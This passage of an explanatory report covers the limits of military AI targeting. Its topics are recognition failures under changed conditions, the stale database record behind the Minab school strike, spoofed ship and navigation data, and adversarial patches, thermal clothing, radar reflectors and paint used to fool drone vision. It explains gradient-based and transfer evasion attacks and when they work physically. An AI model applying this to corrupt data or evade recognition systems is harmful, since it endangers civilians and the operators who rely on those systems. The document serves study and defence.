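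The Maven team then collected satellite images of the tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the models. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover. This recovery is the best evidence that unfamiliar data caused much of the loss, since the task had not become easier. But a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and retraining took time in the opening days of the war, when the US most wanted fast results.

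| Setting | Reported figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early combat trials | About 80% | "Accuracy" | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia | Under 50% | Share of detections that were right | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | "Success rate" | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | "Accuracy" | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% | "Detection scores" | The Wire China |
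| Tanks, all conditions | About 60% | Correct identifications | Nordot |
| Tanks in snow | 30% | Correct identifications | Nordot |

The news site Nordot relayed the table's last two figures from Bloomberg in 2024. Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, but Nordot gives no figure for soldiers in snow. People also find it harder to see a white-covered tank in a white field, so some of the fall from 60% to 30% may be due to the images and not to the model. The model would be mainly at fault if soldiers' accuracy fell only to 80% in snow, but a fall to 45% would mean that the snow had hidden much of what anyone could use to identify a tank.

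The rows also do not form a single series, because they use different measures and probably different models and cameras. The figures for Afghanistan, the Philippines, Somalia and the first weeks in Ukraine all come from Manson's book or interviews, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The drop from desert to jungle is still large enough to take seriously, and it fits the result Simpson described.

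Such software can still be useful despite poor precision if people check its output. In a test that an 18th Airborne Corps officer described to Air & Space Forces Magazine, AI alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%. When the AI pointed people to the places worth examining, they exceeded 95% and finished in about an hour instead of more than five. The analysts lost a little time on the 56% of AI detections that were wrong, but each of those errors could have wasted a missile or killed someone if a weapon had acted on it without a human check.

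More data has not always solved the problem. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, and developers later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data.

### Machine vision on Ukrainian and Russian drones

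Weather and terrain can disrupt both recognition and tracking on a small attack drone. Recognition software classifies the object the camera shows. Tracking software follows an object the pilot has already chosen, and the simplest version follows only a patch of pixels. If the target drives into the shadow of a tree, the pixels darken and the tracker may lose it, even if recognition software would still label it a truck. The Ukrainian company the Fourth Law tries to prevent this with neural networks that recognise the target as it passes through shadow.

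In combat footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The tracker may have lost the vehicle and followed the debris instead, but the footage alone can't rule out a steering fault.

Moving targets remained difficult for drones using machine vision in 2025. In May, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years said the drones had trouble homing in on such targets. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade described much the same problem with vehicles on uneven ground to Euromaidan Press and called the technology "raw, unfinished".

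The manufacturer also said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. This is partly because a target at that distance covers so few pixels. A camera with a 90-degree field of view captures a strip 1,000 metres wide at 500 metres. If the image is 640 pixels across, a tank 7 metres long covers about 4 of them. Retraining cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded, so this is a limit of the optics and not a distribution shift. A narrower lens would give the tank more pixels but show less of the ground around it.

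Other drones do better. Their average recognition range has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat, and to as much as 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which is based on dozens of interviews. CSIS says fog, rain, snow, darkness, dense cities, decoys and jamming can all weaken performance. It does not measure their effects separately, so the difference between 1 and 2 kilometres can't be attributed to bad weather alone.

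An AI model may miss targets for reasons other than changed conditions. In 2026 an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. The developers had trained the model on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. If the test scenes resembled that footage, the model was poor at detecting targets even in familiar conditions. To show that a new environment had made it worse, the testers would need to compare its recall (the share of targets it detected) in the tests with its recall on familiar scenes.

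Even so, drones with imperfect software often have a higher hit rate than drones without it. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. The Fourth Law's founder cited a rise from 20% to 80% in one brigade, though the result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product. Much of the gain comes from strikes that jamming would otherwise have stopped, so a model that loses accuracy in fog may still do better than a skilled pilot who has lost the video feed.

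### Failed trials of boats and aircraft

When an autonomous boat or aircraft fails a trial, the AI model is only one possible cause. Engineers can narrow down the cause if the vehicle recorded its video and commands. A person can watch the video to judge whether the target was visible, and engineers can run the model on it again to see what label it gives. If the view was clear and the label was wrong, the model is at fault. If the label was right and the vehicle still turned the wrong way, the fault is in the control software or the machinery.

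*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a boat trial that went wrong, apparently because of a control fault. A crewed boat was towing an autonomous one out to sea when the autonomous boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode. It turned, tipped the tow boat's captain into the water and came towards the captain. The testers stopped the trial and wrote new safety procedures. Manson's account gives no sign that a recogniser had mistaken the captain for a target. A boat with no AI model could fail in the same way if its autopilot came on at the wrong moment.

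A drone's radio link can also be its weak point. The American company Skydio sent its X2 drones to Ukraine after the 2022 invasion, and they performed badly enough to damage the company's reputation with Ukrainian forces. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, which Russian jammers could easily block. Skydio had designed it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed little or no jamming. Conditions had changed, as they do in a distribution shift, but the failure was in the radio link.

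Bad weather can damage a drone and cause recognition errors in its AI model at the same time. A Ukrainian squad commander told AFP that drones can short-circuit or break in the air in frost, low cloud and fog. The manufacturer Fire Point coats its long-range drones in lard to insulate them from frost. A unit that counted only how many drones failed to reach their targets in fog could not tell short circuits from recognition errors, and might ask for the model to be retrained when the drones needed better seals.

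One trial in western Ukraine is harder to classify. A V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from several angles and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which was supposed to find the car by matching them with its own camera's view. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, and it flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself without the operators' help and reaching the car. The rain clearly started the problem, but the Kyiv Independent's account leaves open whether the D4's blurred images still had enough detail for better software to use.

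Manson also reports that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous attack drones that the US is developing. Even an accurate model could fail for any of the reasons Manson describes: late deliveries, quarrels between offices, companies that preferred their own algorithms to Maven's, and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone.

A successful trial can make an AI system seem more ready than it is. The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale from 1 to 9, and a prototype reaches level 7 when it works in an operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model can reach that level and still fail on inputs outside its training data. The scale was designed mainly for hardware. If a drone passes a trial in the desert, its motor, radio and computer will mostly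 still work together in a jungle, but its recognition model needs another trial there.

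## Outdated and falsified records in targeting systems

When a place changes, its database entry can go out of date without any error message, much as a recognition model can. A wrong record can do more damage than a wrong detection, because a cruise missile can fly to stored coordinates without anyone looking at the building again.

Such records feed decision-support systems, software that combines intelligence and sensor data to suggest targets or courses of action to people. The main American one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven's work on drone video. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems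 for analysing data.

### How one wrong record travels

According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Maven draws on satellite imagery, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within one program. The software can suggest targets, help rank them and recommend munitions, while language models scan and summarise the relevant documents.

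Any system that merges so many kinds of data has to go through similar steps, which an imaginary example can illustrate. An army sold a fuel depot ten years ago, and a bus company now uses it as a garage, but an intelligence database still lists it as a military fuel depot.

The software first works out which records describe the same place, usually by comparing coordinates, names and identification numbers. It attaches a recent satellite picture to the depot's record because the coordinates match. The picture shows a large roof, a paved yard and heavy vehicles, all of which could belong to either a fuel depot or a bus garage. A language model then summarises an old intelligence report that also mentions the depot, but the report's author took the description from the same database.

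The planner now sees a database entry, a picture and a report that agree. If three independent sources each had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But here the report only repeats the database, and the picture fits both uses of the site, so the chance of error is still close to 10%. Merging the records made the entry look better supported but added no evidence about what the building is for.

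A ten-year-old judgement may also look a day old if the screen shows the date the software last imported the record. The system then ranks the depot against other targets, perhaps highly because fuel is valuable, and proposes a weapon. Officers and lawyers review the proposal, but they rely on the description in the record. After they approve it, a crew loads the coordinates into a missile, and every calculation up to that point may have been correct.

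A recogniser that mislabels a vehicle gets another chance when the next video frame arrives. The depot's record stays wrong until somebody edits it.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

The US and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The US campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven helped cut the time needed to build and check a proposed target list from hours to minutes.

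The average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target. Fixed targets such as bases usually come from lists that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Albergotti reports that military lawyers vet these lists and that reviewers check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. For now, AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets.

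Accounts differ on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's figure is so close to the number of targets hit that it may be a loose retelling of that number. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since been replacing Claude in its classified work and was due to finish by October.

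### The strike on the school in Minab

One of the buildings hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Satellite images from 2013 show the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US had classified the building as a naval facility. Later changes to the site were visible from above. The site gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis of satellite imagery in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

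The main US record still showed the school as part of the base, according to New York Times reporting relayed in Newswav's *Trump claims ignorance as Pentagon admits US missile struck girls school*. The outdated data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which gave it to Central Command. Planners there included the school building in their package of targets. An analyst had noticed the changes to the building in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database.

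On the morning of the strike, the school's staff learned that war had begun and started calling parents to collect their children. Many parents said they had half an hour or less. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, quotes a surviving teacher who was in the schoolyard at about 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. A second hit the building less than a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said it struck the prayer room, where staff had taken children to shelter after the first missile. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles. Amnesty International (2026) reports that the attack also hit 12 structures in the compound next door.

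Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count in April, which replaced an earlier official figure of 168. It includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child. Airwars has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and reports at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported the highest toll, 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty's March investigation reported 168 dead, and US senators cited roughly 175 in July, according to the Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto's *Cortez Masto, Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Report on U.S. Bombing* (2026). A figure of 156 or 157 seems the most reliable, because the prosecutor revised the early count down after detailed investigation and Airwars compiled its list name by name.

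### The warnings and the official position

CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The warnings appeared in the platform where staff develop targets and prompted them to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reports that two sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school in Minab.

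According to Bloomberg's slightly different account, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it did not. Both accounts could be true. A warning that a record is ten years old does not show what has changed at the site, and if many records carry the same warning, it does not help staff decide which to check first. The staff may have expected Maven to compare the record with recent pictures and point out the contradiction. It is unclear whether the warnings appeared in Maven itself or in another program.

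The US government has not formally accepted blame. President Trump first said that Iran had hit the school, but WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reported that a preliminary military assessment in March found the US at fault. In June he said that "mistakes are made". In July he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence had played a part, but doubted there could be a conclusive report.

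A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted the findings of the military's investigation in April. In May the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But in July a defence official told CNN that it was "ongoing". CNN found that the military had never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One US official said the investigation had replaced that stage, but another source said the military could have done both at once.

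Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays another Bloomberg report, from October, that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them in the month that followed.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the US carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. It said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes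 in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

### Old data or a system that was too fast

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed human error. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. If they are right, more AI might have prevented the strike, because software could have compared new pictures with old ones for every site on the target list and searched the web for each address. One reason for the neglect is that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

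Armed forces made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and that US databases still placed the embassy at its old address. China did not accept this explanation.

The other explanation places more emphasis on the speed and scale of the campaign. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation lists overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. With Maven, planners could prepare far more targets than the remaining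 staff could check.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, but not that Palantir had agreed to provide one.

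The evidence that an old record caused the error is strong. Satellite pictures show the changes at the site, and several news organisations' sources agree about the database. The evidence about AI is weaker because it relies on anonymous descriptions of an unpublished report. No published evidence shows that a model labelled the school a military building.

Commanders under orders to open the war with a massive attack might have skipped the warnings even without Maven. But if each target had still needed hours of work, the list would probably have been shorter, and the staff would have had to look at each site for longer. The school was on the list because of old data, and the pace of the campaign helps to explain why nobody removed it.

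The effect of scale is easy to calculate with illustrative figures, which do not come from the Iran campaign. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets and 0.5% of the records are stale, and a review catches 80% of the stale ones:

1,000 × 0.005 = 5 wrong targets

5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 wrong target left after review

That is an average. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrong target gets through is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The table compares this case with a shorter list and with a hurried review.

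| Targets | Stale records | Share caught by review | Wrong targets left, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 80% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 80% | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 40% | 3 | 95% |

If planners lengthen the list from 200 targets to 1,000 and the review catches 40 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, the average number of wrong strikes rises fifteenfold, even though the records are no worse than before. In practice, errors also tend to cluster. If an agency has neglected a whole category, such as naval bases, most of the stale records may be there, and a reviewer who checks a random sample of all targets could miss them.

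The 80% figure also depends on reviewers having new information. Albergotti notes that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the Minab target unless they compared current pictures with older ones. A second reviewer who reads the same old record will usually agree with the first.

### Whether the Minab case is AI corruption

The case meets most of the National Academies committee's definition, because the DIA's record was part of the data behind the target and the result was badly misleading. It is harder to call the case "manipulation", because nobody changed the record when builders changed the site. The same difficulty arose with the summer-trained model that misses vehicles in snow.

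Under the wider definition, which includes the snow, a stale record in a system like Maven is AI corruption. Whether Minab qualifies depends on how much of the work on this target went through Maven, which has not been published. If the school came straight from Central Command's old list and Maven only displayed it, calling the strike AI corruption would be technically right but would tell an engineer little, since no change to a model would have helped. If planners relied on Maven to check the record, the term would be more useful, because the missing check was a weakness of the system.

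Testers could check whether outdated records go unnoticed by planting a few that they know are outdated and counting how many the staff and the software find. Comparing Maven's performance with a baseline would not settle this, because the system may have worked exactly as it did when Palantir delivered it, and a test with up-to-date records would have found nothing wrong.

### False positions and planted reports

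An enemy can also falsify records. This clearly fits the committee's definition because it is deliberate manipulation of the system's data.

Records of ships' positions are easy to falsify. Most large ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio so that other ships can avoid it. The standard message contains no proof of who sent it, so anyone with suitable equipment can broadcast under another ship's identification number. Someone who supplies data to a tracking website can also invent a voyage without using a radio. Software that merges records by identification number will then attach the false track to the real ship's entry.

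In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed two NATO warships, the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen, leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and sailing close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea. Live webcams showed both ships still at the quay in Odesa. No one has publicly proved who created the tracks.

Attackers can also fake satellite navigation signals. A receiver works out its position from the arrival times of very weak signals from several satellites. An attacker on the ground can send stronger imitations with slightly different timing, so that the receiver calculates the wrong position. In June 2017, more than 20 ships in the Black Sea reported positions at an airport. Their crews could see that they were still at sea, but a distant computer that received only their AIS messages could not have detected the error. Military receivers use encrypted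 signals, which are much harder to imitate.

In 1944, British-controlled double agents told Germany about a large, mostly fictitious army group in south-east England. German intelligence added the group's divisions to its records of Allied strength, and commanders kept troops near Calais after the Normandy landings. The deception worked partly because false radio traffic and dummy equipment supported the agents' reports. The same method could work against a modern system that looks for agreement between sources if the enemy controls several of them.

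In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyse huge datasets, corrupting an enemy's data can become a military strategy. They point to Maven's use in Iran and to similar systems in Russia, China and Israel. Iran has reportedly also used commercial AI models to find and target US bases, so a country with no system like Maven could still be vulnerable to false data.

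The spread of these systems is well documented, but the strategy is still mostly a forecast. The ship and navigation cases show that false positions can enter widely used data, but not that one reached a military decision-support system or changed what anyone attacked. There is no public case of an enemy planting a record in Maven that led to a strike, though both sides would have reasons to keep one secret. Minab is only indirect evidence. It shows that a wrong record can survive every review, but that record had once been accurate, and it was in an American database that an outsider could not easily alter.

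A large amount of false data might help an enemy even if reviewers caught most of it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a list holds 1,000 candidate targets, 995 of them genuine. If the enemy's false signals and reports add 200 more, the genuine share falls from 99.5% to about 83%. A staff that can check 100 candidates a day then needs two extra days, which gives commanders in a hurry a stronger reason to skip the checks.

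Staff can defend against falsified records by comparing each report with a source that the enemy would have to deceive separately. A radar satellite can show whether a ship is where its AIS signal places it, and a new photograph can show whether a supposed command post has any vehicles outside. Civilian users often have fewer ways to check. Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data for military purposes could have profound implications for civilians. For example, merchant ships use the same AIS signals to avoid collisions.

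## Deceiving sensors with paint, patches and decoys

An enemy with no access to a database or a drone's software can still change the objects in front of the drone's camera. An evasion attack makes a trained model give a wrong answer by changing its sensor input, without altering the model itself. A printed pattern on a truck's roof or paint over the whole truck can do this. A decoy gives the model something to detect where there is no real target.

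Most researchers who study evasion calculate which pattern will most disrupt a particular model. Russian forces appear to have tried a simpler method, putting tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks.

### How small changes add up

During training, software adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. An attacker can reverse the process by leaving the weights alone and adjusting the picture to raise the loss. If x is the picture, y the right label, d the change and L the loss, the attacker has to:

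find the d that maximises L(x + d, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

The limit ε is usually so small that a person would not notice the change.

A linear model shows why such a small change can be enough. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "truck". Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, which is about 5 steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the small changes then push the score in the same direction:

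10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

If a detector's raw score for a truck falls from 1 to −1, the standard conversion formula gives a confidence of 0.27 instead of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector no longer draws a box around the truck.

Random noise of the same strength moves the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes of 0.02 typically move the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's result. A model can therefore classify a grainy picture correctly and misclassify one that looks cleaner.

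A neural network behaves roughly like a linear model when the changes to its input are small. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and changes each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. This calculation requires the model's weights.

### Attacks on a model the attacker has never seen

An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can train a substitute model, calculate an attack against it and try the result on the target. This often works because models that learn to recognise the same objects from similar pictures rely on similar features. In the linear example, suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for 75% of the pixels. Changing those pixels lowers the target's score by 1.5 and changing the rest raises it by 0.5, so the attack still lowers the score by 1. If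 the signs agreed for only half the pixels, the attack would have no effect on average.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy, then attacked it with five levels of knowledge.

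| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the network's design nor its training data | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| The design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker made the model almost useless. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%, so secrecy gave this model little protection. However, the test was easy for the attacker, who could change every pixel directly. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will differ between models.

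### From pixels to paint

An enemy on the ground cannot change every pixel in a drone's picture, so researchers study patches, which cover a limited area but can have any colours. Because a patch has to work in many pictures, they choose the one that raises the model's average loss across simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions.

A patch is much less effective when it has to work in many pictures instead of one. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) simulated two-metre decals on vehicles seen from a drone in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. Their main target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a picture as "vehicle" or something else. A patch designed for a single picture made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch itself. A patch that had to work in all the pictures made it miss only 6.5% of those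 pixels, and 3% when it was also limited to printable designs. The pictures in some papers may therefore show attacks that would work from only one camera position.

Distance removes detail. The decal in this study was 256 elements across, but a camera that records 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel captures a two-metre decal in about 36 pixels. Some seven elements merge into each pixel, and any finer pattern averages out. The simulated success rate against the segmentation model fell steeply with height when the camera looked almost straight down:

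| Height of the camera | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 19–30 metres | 69% |
| 30–40 metres | 18% |
| 40–50 metres | 7% |
| 50–63 metres | 4% |

Success also depended on the viewing angle, falling across all heights from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light made less difference, with rates between 11% and 17% for morning, midday and evening. No printer can reproduce every colour on a screen, but restricting the decal to colours the printer used could produce did not consistently weaken it.

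A second type of sensor also makes deception harder, because a printed patch changes the truck's colours but not the heat of its engine or the way its body reflects radar. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors for this reason, though they warn against a simple majority vote. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, but its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, discarding the earlier tracking data each time. No attacker was involved, but the crash shows that several sensors can fail on the same unfamiliar object.

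### Trials with vehicles seen from above

Zhang and colleagues also tested patches outdoors, attaching them to a Jeep and driving it around a remote site while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet, or about 120 metres. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detectors. Patches inserted digitally into the video reduced detection to almost nothing. Printed patches could confuse the detectors at about 100 feet, where they identified one Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above that height because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance from much greater distances.

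*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports better results for the attacker. The patch was a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof. In a street filmed from about 40 metres up, it reduced the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of normal. A car that normally scored 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.31, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. In a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres, the scores fell to between 21% and 75% of normal. At 75%, the same car would score 0.67 and still be detected.

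The best position for the patch also changed outdoors. In digital tests, strips laid around the car reduced scores by 86% and a roof patch by 73%. Printed patches generally worked better on the roof, probably because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground are easily misaligned or partly hidden. Woo and Lee cite a 2022 study by Du and colleagues for the physical measurements. The detector dates from 2018, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

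These trials seem to contradict RAND's, since patches worked at 60 metres in one and failed above 30 in the other. Height matters less than how many pixels cover the patch, which also depends on the lens and resolution. A drone at 60 metres with a zoom lens can record a pattern in more detail than one at 30 metres with a wide-angle lens. The trials also used different detectors and patches.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal, but they put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that imitated a drone's view. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the range of their simulation, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. It succeeded only once, at a distance closer than the simulated range. If the decal's true success rate within that range were above 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be below 5%. The test therefore rules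 out a high success rate under those conditions, but not the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. The researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

Video gives the defender more chances to detect a patched vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough for good software to track it. This interval is correct for video at 30 frames per second if the patch's success in each frame is independent of the others. But neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be longer.

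### Heat and radar

A thermal camera records heat, so a coloured pattern may be invisible to it. Early infrared attacks used light bulbs or heating films. According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), these needed a power supply and careful control, and were hard to hide from ordinary cameras.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues instead stuck squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, inside ordinary-looking clothes. The squares appear as cold patches to a thermal camera. When the researchers calculated the best positions for the squares, the clothes defeated a person detector 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% when the squares were placed randomly.

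The small loss outdoors may not hold for a surveillance drone, because the tests took place at ground level and a drone would see the clothes from above and probably from further away. In open air, the edges of a heat pattern also blur and its temperatures drift. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes using voltage to change how much heat a surface radiates, which would let a pattern adapt to its surroundings.

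Clothing designed to fool systems that use ordinary cameras has had even higher success rates. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that a calculated camouflage pattern evaded a person detector more than 90% of the time from most directions. But *VFACamou* (2026), which describes camouflage against drones, points out that most earlier studies neglected real-world conditions, and that people can easily see many of their patterns.

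Physical evidence is weakest for attacks on radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes it collects along an aircraft's or satellite's path. An attacker can add bright spots with corner reflectors, which are metal plates set at right angles that send the signal back where it came from. In *SAIPAS* (2025), Lemeire, Law and colleagues simulated four reflectors on and near a vehicle and fooled one recognition model 69% of the time. Unlike earlier simulations, theirs did not assume that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, but it did assume full knowledge of the model. They report that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack.

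In RAND's simulation, a single reflector in the middle of each vehicle reduced a detector's average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. The simulation suggests that a defender might respond by retraining the detector, which recovered to 56% after training on pictures with reflectors. A bright reflector also attracts attention, and an analyst who notices one can send a drone with an ordinary camera to look.

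### Tyres on bombers

From late August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Some observers thought the tyres were makeshift armour against drones. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* links them to Ukrainian missiles that use an infrared picture to find their target. The seeker compares this picture with a stored library of target images, so radio jamming does not affect it.

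Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in September 2024. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She used the example to argue that users in the field should be able to label new pictures and have a model retrained quickly. If retraining takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

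Her account is good evidence of what the tyres were for, although it comes from an American official and not a Russian one. It is weaker evidence that they worked, because she gave no detection rates with and without tyres and named no strike that missed because of them. She was also speaking of computer-vision models in general. A missile that compares its view with a stored picture may not use a trained neural network, so the tyres could work against one kind of software and fail against the other.

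### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns began to appear on social media. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra-like stripes and leaf-like swirls, on Ural and KAMAZ trucks. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels. It resembles the dazzle paint used on British warships in the First World War to make their course and speed harder to judge.

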